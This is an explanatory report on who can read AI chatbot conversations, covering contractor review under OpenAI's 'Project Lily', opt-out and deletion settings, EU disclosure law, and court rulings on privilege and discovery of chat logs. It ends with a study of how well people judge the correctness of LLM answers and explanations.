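Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, yet more of its chats appeared in Google's search results. The comparison is rough, because journalists counted the chats in different ways and ChatGPT offered its option only briefly. Still, it suggests that leaving ChatGPT's box unchecked by default kept most people from making their chats searchable, and that even a confusing choice protects more people than no choice if the default is safe.

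### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the second practice, in which contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations, and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The report drew on leaked internal documents and on real prompts that 404 Media had seen.

The work is repetitive and well paid, at more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and look for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. They flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not claim to have a human life, for instance by beginning a sentence with "as a chef".

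These rules target a chatbot's human manner and its readiness to agree, both of which may lead people to trust it too much. Project Lily may therefore help users judge how much to trust ChatGPT's answers, even though it depends on a practice that many of them don't know about.

Reviewers do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person from earlier chats. The summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Tech Times UK reports that it can also show hobbies and personal background. A reviewer who opens a question about a lease could thus learn about an illness that the tenant mentioned months earlier in a different chat.

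### What the filter can miss

Before a chat reaches a reviewer, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove personal information. OpenAI admits that sensitive details can still get through. On its page about the filter, the company warns that the model makes mistakes, misses uncommon identifiers and removes too little when it has little context.

This makes short chats especially hard to filter. If a chat contains only "What should I pack for Jordan?", a filter cannot easily determine whether Jordan is a country or the user's son. Ten more lines about school and swimming lessons would probably show that Jordan is the son.

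A filter that caught every name and address would still leave other clues about the user. Wang and colleagues found that people struggle to hide such clues from a model, and human readers can use them too. For example, a user who mentions being the only midwife on a small island has identified herself to anyone who knows the island.

Most contractors have no reason to work out who wrote a prompt, and OpenAI's policy imposes confidentiality requirements on people who have access. The danger is greater if a reviewer happens to know the user or if the material leaves the company. Some material already has, since 404 Media saw real users' prompts.

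Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, does not regard the project as a scandal. He stresses that no hacker was involved, that no access control failed, and that human rating is a standard part of training large language models. He thinks the programme is new in its size and its use of real chats. He is right that human rating is standard but probably wrong that using real prompts is new. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors who wrote and rated answers, largely to prompts that customers had submitted. Those customers, however, were mostly trying out a developer's tool, and a recurring notice told them that OpenAI could use their data for training. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users, many of whom treat it as a therapist or a friend.

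### Did users know?

Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats, and the person said no. One insider's impression is weak evidence, but a survey from before the leak supports it. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They described ten situations and asked participants whether they had heard of each, thought it possible and found it worrying.

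About 76% had heard that companies use chats to train their models, but only 40% had heard that a company's staff may read the chats. At least 36% had therefore heard about training but not about human readers. Developers connect the two because improving a model requires people to judge its answers, but "training" may sound to users like something that happens entirely inside a computer. The survey asked only about a company's own staff, and even fewer users may have heard that outside contractors may read chats.

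Once they read the scenario, 91% of participants thought it possible that staff read chats. About a quarter were quite or very concerned about this, while 48% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. They worried much more about companies using chats to build financial profiles. But the scenario was one line about somebody else and included no summary of that person's past. Some participants might object more strongly to a contractor reading their own chats.

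Even the figure for training may be too high for users in general. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of about 900 UK users, 54% did not know that a company could use their data to improve a model. More than 70% of Malki and colleagues' participants had completed higher education, which may explain part of the difference. The questions also differed, and people can easily say they have heard of something after reading a description of it.

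### What opting out changes

OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. In 2025, the setting was labeled "Improve the model for everyone", with no mention of human readers. A user could leave it on out of goodwill without realizing that a contractor might read their chats.

When *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined ChatGPT's settings, users who turned off training also lost their chat history. All but one of the study's participants found the switch, but none found the separate form that would have let them opt out and keep their history. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but few people seem to have taken advantage of this. Among Malki and colleagues' participants, 29% knew they could opt out of training and 7% had done so. Most of those who knew had left the setting alone, which is consistent with how little they worried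 about training.

OpenAI's promise to people who opt out covers new conversations. Since Project Lily exists to improve the models, the opt-out should keep those conversations away from its reviewers. It has three limits:

- **Old chats.** The setting does not undo training that has already happened, and the promise does not extend to chats from before the change.
- **Feedback.** Under OpenAI's rules as they stood in 2025, a user who had opted out but gave a reply a thumbs up or down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation.
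- **Other reasons for access.** Improving models is only one of the purposes for which OpenAI lets staff and service providers see chats. Safety teams that look for threats of harm work separately from Project Lily, and opting out of training does not stop them.

### What people think the settings do

Malki and colleagues showed their participants mock-ups of a privacy screen and asked what would happen if someone opted out of training or deleted their chats. OpenAI's policies bear out some of their beliefs and contradict others:

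| Belief | Share who held it | Under OpenAI's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out stops future training but leaves what the model has learned | 54% | Right for new chats |
| Opting out also removes what the model has learned | 36% | Wrong |
| Opting out has no effect | 10% | Wrong, if OpenAI keeps its promise |
| Deleting the chat history erases it permanently at once | 76% | Wrong, since it normally takes up to 30 days |
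| Deleting it also removes what the model has learned, at once or within days | 43% | Wrong |

The beliefs about what a model has learned are wrong because training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings instead of storing chats in a list. Each text slightly affects many of those settings, so a company can delete its copy of a chat without removing the chat's effect on the model. Removing that effect for certain would require retraining the model without the chat, which no company could afford to do for every deletion request. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model, but Malki and colleagues found no company using it widely for language models.

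The trace most chats leave is probably too faint to matter, but Wang and colleagues cite research showing that names and email addresses can be recovered from a model even when they appeared only once in its training data.

The 30-day delay also has exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons, and a court order can override a user's deletion. OpenAI also exempted chats it had already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account. Chats prepared for human review might fall under this exception, so deleting one from the sidebar might not delete the reviewers' copy.

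The survey's evidence on this point is limited because its mock-ups showed an invented chatbot, so no answer was strictly right, and participants had to choose from a short list of outcomes. Some of the 36% may have picked the most reassuring option without having thought about it. The mistake matters most for people who type something first and rely on the settings to remove it later. Deleting chats was the most common precaution in the survey, and 31% had done it.

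### Human review at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic told 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who switch the relevant setting on, and that Anthropic first removes account identifiers. However, when Anthropic introduced the choice in August 2025, TechCrunch reported that the window shown to existing users had a prominent button for accepting the new terms and a much smaller switch for training, already set to "on". Someone who accepted the terms without looking at the switch would also have agreed to training.

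Google is more open about human review. It tells users in Gemini, its chatbot, that humans review some saved chats. In Gemini's 2025 privacy notice, Google also asked users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and disclosed that it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. A Gemini user who read the notice would have known more than most ChatGPT users about who might read a chat, but would have had less power to delete one.

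It would be useful to know whether Gemini's short notice about human review works. If a survey found that Gemini users were no more aware of the practice than ChatGPT users, that would be a good reason to doubt the value of such notices.

### A misread control and an unseen default

Users who published their chats had misread a checkbox, while people whose chats went to reviewers had usually done nothing and hadn't noticed the default that applied to them. The checkbox mistake affected a small fraction of users but could expose a chat to anyone with a search engine. The training default covers everyone on a personal account who has not opted out, but a chat selected for review goes to paid reviewers who never see the username.

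OpenAI lost little by removing the box to fix the first problem, because few people wanted their chats on Google. It would lose much more by ending human review, because the reviewers' judgements help to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to pose as a person. That gives the company reason to keep the default and explain it better, but also some reason not to explain it too well, since users who understood it might opt out.

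404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. Constantin writes that OpenAI did not answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the story had appeared. OpenAI's policy also states that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access content to improve its models. Users could find this information if they looked, but they would have to suspect that people might read their chats before thinking to look.

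Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that outside companies reviewed millions of chats without users' consent. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. The wording of OpenAI's policy will probably matter, because users who accepted terms that mention service providers may have agreed to more than they realised.

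Many users seem to have relied on a nonexistent technical barrier to keep other people from reading their chats. They may have assumed that only the machine would see what they wrote, but OpenAI never promised this. Some designs make it technically impossible for a provider to read chats, but ChatGPT's ordinary service doesn't use one.

### What EU law requires companies to tell users

European law gives users a right to some of this information. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, but had not told the writers it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees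 privacy in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them.

The SRB argued that Deloitte could not tell who had written what, but the court held that this did not affect the duty to inform. When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it if the organisation itself can identify them. The SRB could match the codes to the names, so it had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their data.

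Project Lily is a close parallel. OpenAI withholds usernames from its reviewers but knows whose account each chat came from. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them. The ruling concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies, has nearly identical rules on this point.

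The ruling settles who must inform users, and when, but leaves open how specific the information has to be, so Constantin goes too far in writing that it settled "the part that matters". The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each firm, so OpenAI can argue that "trusted service providers" covers its contractors. But the GDPR also requires clear and plain language, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether the phrase meets that standard if most readers would not understand from it that a stranger may read their chats.

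## Chats that became evidence in court

A provider cannot guarantee that a court won't use a chat as evidence, even if it promises to keep its own staff from accessing it. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher, because much of the evidence that police and lawyers collect never becomes public.

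Chats reach the courts in several ways. Police find some on phones and computers, and lawyers obtain others through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material. When a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over his mental health, defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement. OpenAI also contacts the police if its reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others. It alerted the FBI to a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

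Police rarely get chats from OpenAI itself. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data from just over 80 accounts, or about one account for every 10 million weekly users. That figure leaves out chats that police find on a suspect's devices, which is how the best-known case began.

### The documents Bradley Heppner wrote with Claude

In autumn 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized devices holding about 31 documents of his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had written them after he received a subpoena and knew he was a target. They set out a possible defence, and some of what he typed had come from his lawyers. He later shared the documents with the lawyers, who told the government that they were privileged.

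In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that attorney-client privilege protected the documents. He believed he was the first judge in the country to face the question. For the privilege to apply, a communication must be between a client and a lawyer, both must keep it confidential, and it must serve to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and probably all three.

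Rakoff began by noting that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to decide the question of privilege. Some commentators had argued that this should not matter, because typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either.

Rakoff then held that the chats were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collects what they type and what Claude produces, uses this data for training, and may disclose it to third parties, including regulators. The policy allows disclosure in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

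Rakoff called his last reason a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. But they had not told him to, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude itself. He decided Heppner was not, because Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, the reply was that it was not a lawyer and that the user should consult one. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a man who asks a chatbot to help plan his defence evidently wants something very like legal advice, even if the disclaimer is good evidence that Anthropic does not offer it.

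Sending the documents to his lawyers did not help Heppner, since an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it. Rakoff added that Heppner would have given up any privilege in what he typed by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose the email's privilege.

The confidentiality ruling has the widest reach, because it could apply to anyone who accepts a similar policy, but Rakoff did not need it to decide the case. His summary of the policy was also broader than Anthropic's practice in February 2025, when the version he cited took effect. The company did not train on consumers' chats by default then, and it did not ask consumers for permission to do so until that August.

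### Work product, and use directed by a lawyer

Heppner's lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. It is weaker than privilege in that an opponent who shows a substantial need for the material can sometimes get it. It is stronger in that sharing the material with an outsider, which usually ends privilege, generally doesn't end the protection unless an opponent gets the material or becomes much more likely to get it.

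Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. It did not cover Heppner's documents because he had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure that shields documents a defendant has made for his own defence, but that rule limits what the government can demand in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant.

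Rakoff left open whether privilege could apply if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional working as a lawyer's agent. Courts have long extended privilege to some such helpers, and the standard example is an accountant who explains a client's books to the client's lawyer. The law firm Venable, in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*, thinks the argument would be stronger for business chatbots, whose providers typically promise confidentiality and agree not to train on the data. That is a sensible reading, but Rakoff's remark was tentative and he did not consider business products.

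### Rulings that went the other way

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a judge in Michigan protected another litigant's chats. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a lawsuit against the company Gilbarco, which demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) rejected the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He held that a person without a lawyer can claim work-product protection and that Warner had not lost it by using ChatGPT, since chatbots are "tools, not persons" and she had disclosed nothing to an opponent. The ruling carries limited weight on this point because Patti had already rejected the demand as too late and also thought the material irrelevant.

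In March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) responded directly to Rakoff in a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* She accepted that companies collect chats and train on them but denied that this ends all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google can access millions of people's emails, yet courts have not concluded that every Gmail user has given up confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email, because chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to confide. She therefore saw the misplaced trust that earlier researchers described as grounds for protecting users, whereas Rakoff held users to the written policy.

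Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. First, it was a criminal case, whereas the federal rule for civil cases expressly protects material prepared "by or for" a party. Second, Heppner had lawyers but acted apart from them, while someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. In June, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) followed Dominguez Braswell's reasoning in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York state case, and blocked a subpoena that would have required OpenAI to hand over a self-represented defendant's chats.

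*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, calls *Heppner* the lone outlier and argues that differences in the facts explain most of the conflict. It says all four civil rulings it discusses distinguish *Heppner*, though Patti's order does not mention the case. The facts explain less than the article suggests, because one of those four rulings, from the Texas Business Court, protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in an ordinary commercial dispute between companies, and that litigant had lawyers, as Heppner did. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge read the conversations privately before he ruled.

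The difference between criminal and civil cases also doesn't fully explain why the decisions conflict. Rakoff wrote that he disagreed with an earlier civil ruling from his own district, which had protected material a plaintiff prepared without a lawyer's direction. He and Dominguez Braswell seem to disagree about whose thinking the doctrine protects. Both are trial-level judges, so neither's view binds the other, and the question will remain open until appeal courts settle it.

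According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a Florida federal court held in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* in October that work-product protection can apply even if no lawyer directed the use of AI. But the court refused to protect all of the defendant's chats as a block. The defendant must show, document by document, that it prepared the material for litigation.

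These rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit, but none of them treats a chatbot as a lawyer. They would cover a tenant who uses a chatbot to draft arguments for an eviction hearing, but probably not one who asked it about the lease a year earlier, before any dispute. They do not protect what someone tells a chatbot in confidence about depression.

Protection for a litigant's own thinking does not extend to everything else they put into a chatbot. Dominguez Braswell made the plaintiff name any AI tool he had used with the other side's confidential documents and barred him from putting those documents into mainstream chatbots. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a case in which a self-represented defendant gave OpenAI's Codex program access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed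 on his own drive. The judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. The defendant's mistake is easy to make because a program can send a file's contents elsewhere while the file stays in its folder.

### Deleted chats and 20 million logs

Unlike Heppner, most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep or hand over in the copyright litigation in New York had nothing to do with the case. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for training its models on their work, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced it. They worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would delete the evidence.

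On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The order overrode OpenAI's usual promise of 30-day deletion. It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, were exempt, as were developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their data.

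OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept the data it had set aside between April and September. If a user deleted a conversation that June, OpenAI still had a copy, even though the user had done everything the settings allowed. Developers with zero-retention agreements were safer because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve, a technical limit that protected them better than a promise to delete would have.

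At the publishers' request, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. A district judge upheld her orders on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that Wang applied the ordinary tests of discovery and found the logs relevant and the burden proportionate. Removing names and limiting who could see the logs through a protective order eased the privacy concerns. In March, another order required OpenAI to produce tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal (Schliep, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*, 2026).

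The 20 million logs in the sample are a small share of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. If OpenAI drew them at random from 20 billion, it picked one log in 1,000, and a user with 500 chats in that pool had a 39% chance of having at least one selected. The publishers' lawyers were not interested in users' identities, but the tests of rewritten texts and OpenAI's own filter showed that removing names does not remove every clue to who someone is.

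Wang had earlier refused to make the New York Times hand over logs of its own use of AI, mainly because they had little to do with the central question in the case, whereas ChatGPT's output was central to it. The newspaper had also argued that it would have to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. The newspaper could present its objections in detail, but ChatGPT's users depended largely on OpenAI to speak for them, and OpenAI had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers.

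### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats

OpenAI's interests again aligned with a user's privacy in lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing the company. OpenAI asked the court to keep her chat logs secret, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

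American courts start from a presumption that the public may see their records, so OpenAI had to show specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley considered a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the chats. She found OpenAI's other arguments no better:

| OpenAI's argument | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for secrecy |
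| British Columbia's privacy law protects the attacker's information | The reference was vague, nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the province itself opposed secrecy |
| The US Stored Communications Act forbids disclosure | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

She set the release for 8 December. At the plaintiffs' request, she held back chats about weapons and explosives and gave the two sides 14 days to propose how to seal them. She refused their request to redact sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

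The part of Corley's decision that matters most to other users concerns the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law generally stops email companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, who have to get them from the sender or recipient instead. If it does not cover chatbots, a former business partner or spouse could subpoena OpenAI for a person's chats more easily than Google for that person's emails. Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT, not that it never can. But users who assume that their chats are at least as protected as their emails may be wrong.

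### Does a published policy give users notice?

Rakoff wrote that Anthropic's policy "clearly puts Claude's users on notice" that the company may disclose their data. OpenAI relies on the same premise in a lawsuit by a ChatGPT user who alleges that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the case, arguing that the user had consented to terms and a policy that "expressly inform users" of possible disclosure to third parties (quoted in MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

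The premise is false as a description of what users know. When the Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in 2019, only 9% said they always read a privacy policy before agreeing to it, and 36% said they never did. Even these answers may overstate how much people read. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. The average reading time was 73 seconds, though the text should have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. They had little at stake, and someone about to describe a crime or an illness might read more carefully. But most of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees, who confided in chatbots about their mental health, never read privacy policies either.

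The law holds people to terms they have not read because otherwise they could escape a contract by not reading it, and a company could never rely on its own contracts. This is a reasonable way to assign risk when a user has clicked "agree", and it gives OpenAI a respectable defence in the case over Meta and Google if its policy actually described the disclosures.

It works less well as an answer to Rakoff's question of what Heppner could reasonably expect. People form expectations from how a service looks and how similar services behave. Dominguez Braswell took account of this when she found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from a chatbot even while knowing that a company stores the chats. If Heppner had read carefully, he would have learned that Anthropic might disclose his data in litigation, but not that he could therefore lose the protection his notes might have had on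 paper.

In the California case, OpenAI maintains that users agreed to let it disclose their prompts, while in the copyright and Tumbler Ridge cases it invoked privacy to keep chats from other people. These positions are compatible, since a user might accept disclosure to a company's partners and still object to disclosure to a newspaper's lawyers. But a user who heard only the second argument would be far too confident that their chats are kept private from the company's partners.

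### Should chats with an AI have a privilege of their own?

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor and suggested an "AI privilege". The next month he told the podcaster Theo Von that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that the law should protect those chats as it protects conversations with a therapist. In September, OpenAI said it was pressing policymakers for such a rule.

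The proposal would particularly help people who turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer or a therapist, and so don't get the privilege that comes with professional advice. Dominguez Braswell worried about a similar inequality when she refused to make protection depend on having a lawyer.

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, opposes the idea in his 2025 essay *Against an AI Privilege*. In the passages that Rakoff quotes, Robbins argues that every recognised privilege rests on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot cannot owe anyone a duty or lose a licence. But American law also protects some confidences between spouses, who need no licence, so the argument depends on whether the relationship has to be human. Altman would presumably answer that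 privilege should depend on what the person needs, whoever or whatever is listening.

When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, it reasoned that patients would not speak freely without one, so courts would gain little by refusing it because most of the evidence they wanted would never exist. Chatbot users already speak freely without a privilege, so granting one would deprive courts of evidence that does exist. This favours Robbins's position over Altman's, unless people confide mainly because they wrongly believe the law protects them. If so, they may stop confiding as cases like Heppner's become better known, which would strengthen Altman's argument.

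Altman's proposal would also help OpenAI, which has had to produce chats in lawsuits against it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a privilege might have kept some of the attacker's chats from her victims' families, since lawyer-client privilege survives the client's death. Privilege does not cover advice sought to commit a crime, so the chats about her planning would probably have been disclosed. Her chats about her mental health might have stayed private, and Corley considered ChatGPT's responses to them central to the case.

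A narrower rule could avoid part of this problem. It could bar prosecutors and opposing litigants from using chats against the person who wrote them, with exceptions for threats and planned crimes, but leave the chats available in lawsuits over what the chatbot did. Heppner might have kept his 31 documents out of his trial under such a rule, and OpenAI would still have had to produce the Tumbler Ridge logs.

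## An experiment on how sure people are of a chatbot's answers

Most users have little to go on except the answer itself when deciding whether a chatbot is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people make that judgement in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants generally overestimated how often the models were right, and they were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, but the explanations participants read did not convey that information.

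### Models, questions and participants

The researchers used three models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For the trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true". These probabilities are the study's "model confidence". Chatbot users do not normally see them.

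Each model then wrote an explanation for the answer it had given. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Those with multiple-choice questions also picked an answer themselves. A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. All 301 participants were native English speakers in the US, recruited through Prolific.

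The researchers chose trivia questions on which the model's confidence ranged from low to high, so participants saw many doubtful answers. This selection made the questions much harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment.

### Calibration error and AUC

The study scores confidence in two ways, and the same formulas work for a model's confidence and a reader's:

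- **Expected calibration error** is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the distance in each group, and give larger groups more weight. A perfect score is 0.
- **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

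(The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. Counting them as half is the usual convention, and it is what makes 0.5 the score for someone who gives every answer the same confidence.)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and readers see equally fluent wording every time:

| Answers | Right | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 85% |

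The model's calibration error is 0, because 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are right. Its AUC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The model is more confident in the right answer in 1,125 pairs, equally confident in both answers in 850, and more confident in the wrong answer in 125. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.74.

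The readers gave every answer 85% confidence, but only 70% of the answers were right, so their calibration error is 0.15. Their AUC is 0.5 because they gave right and wrong answers the same confidence. If they learned that the model was right 70% of the time and gave every answer 70%, their calibration error would fall to 0, but their AUC would still be 0.5 and they still wouldn't know which answers to check.

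The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's AUC and the model's. It resembles what Lee and See called resolution, but concerns single answers from one model instead of differences between systems.

### How people did with ordinary explanations

People did worse than model confidence on both measures, for all three models:

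| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | AUC: model | AUC: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The discrimination gap is the more solid result. It was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and largest for GPT-4o mini, the most accurate. Given one right and one wrong answer, people favoured the right one only about 59% of the time.

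The calibration gap varied much more. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people were too confident, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. That gap may be smaller because GPT-4o mini was the only model to answer trivia, and participants may have known some of those answers, so the result doesn't show that people overrate better models less.

The choice of questions also affects the calibration results, since participants couldn't know how many hard ones the researchers had picked. Someone who expected GPT-4o mini to get 80% of trivia questions right would have been slightly too pessimistic about the full sample but 17 points too optimistic about the selection. The choice of questions does not explain why people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2 on exam questions, since it was right about half the time on both the full set and the selection.

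Participants also relied heavily on the models, picking the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Following the model was therefore sensible for these participants, even though they were too sure of its answers.

Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers to questions about it. Knowing the answer to the particular question probably matters more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) concludes that people who are familiar with a problem can check an AI's answer without an explanation.

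### Longer explanations raised confidence

The second experiment compared long explanations, short explanations and no explanation. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Responses with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

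The longer explanations could not have made the answers more accurate, because the model chose each answer before writing the explanation. They also did not help readers spot mistakes, though they could have exposed bad reasoning. The average AUC was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none.

Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of quality. Length is no better a sign than fluency, since a chatbot can write at length about anything. The finding may apply less to newer "reasoning" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could contain real clues about where the model went wrong, though a user would still have to read it critically.

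Explanations have caused similar problems in other studies. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI's explanation along with its answer trusted the AI more and caught fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence:

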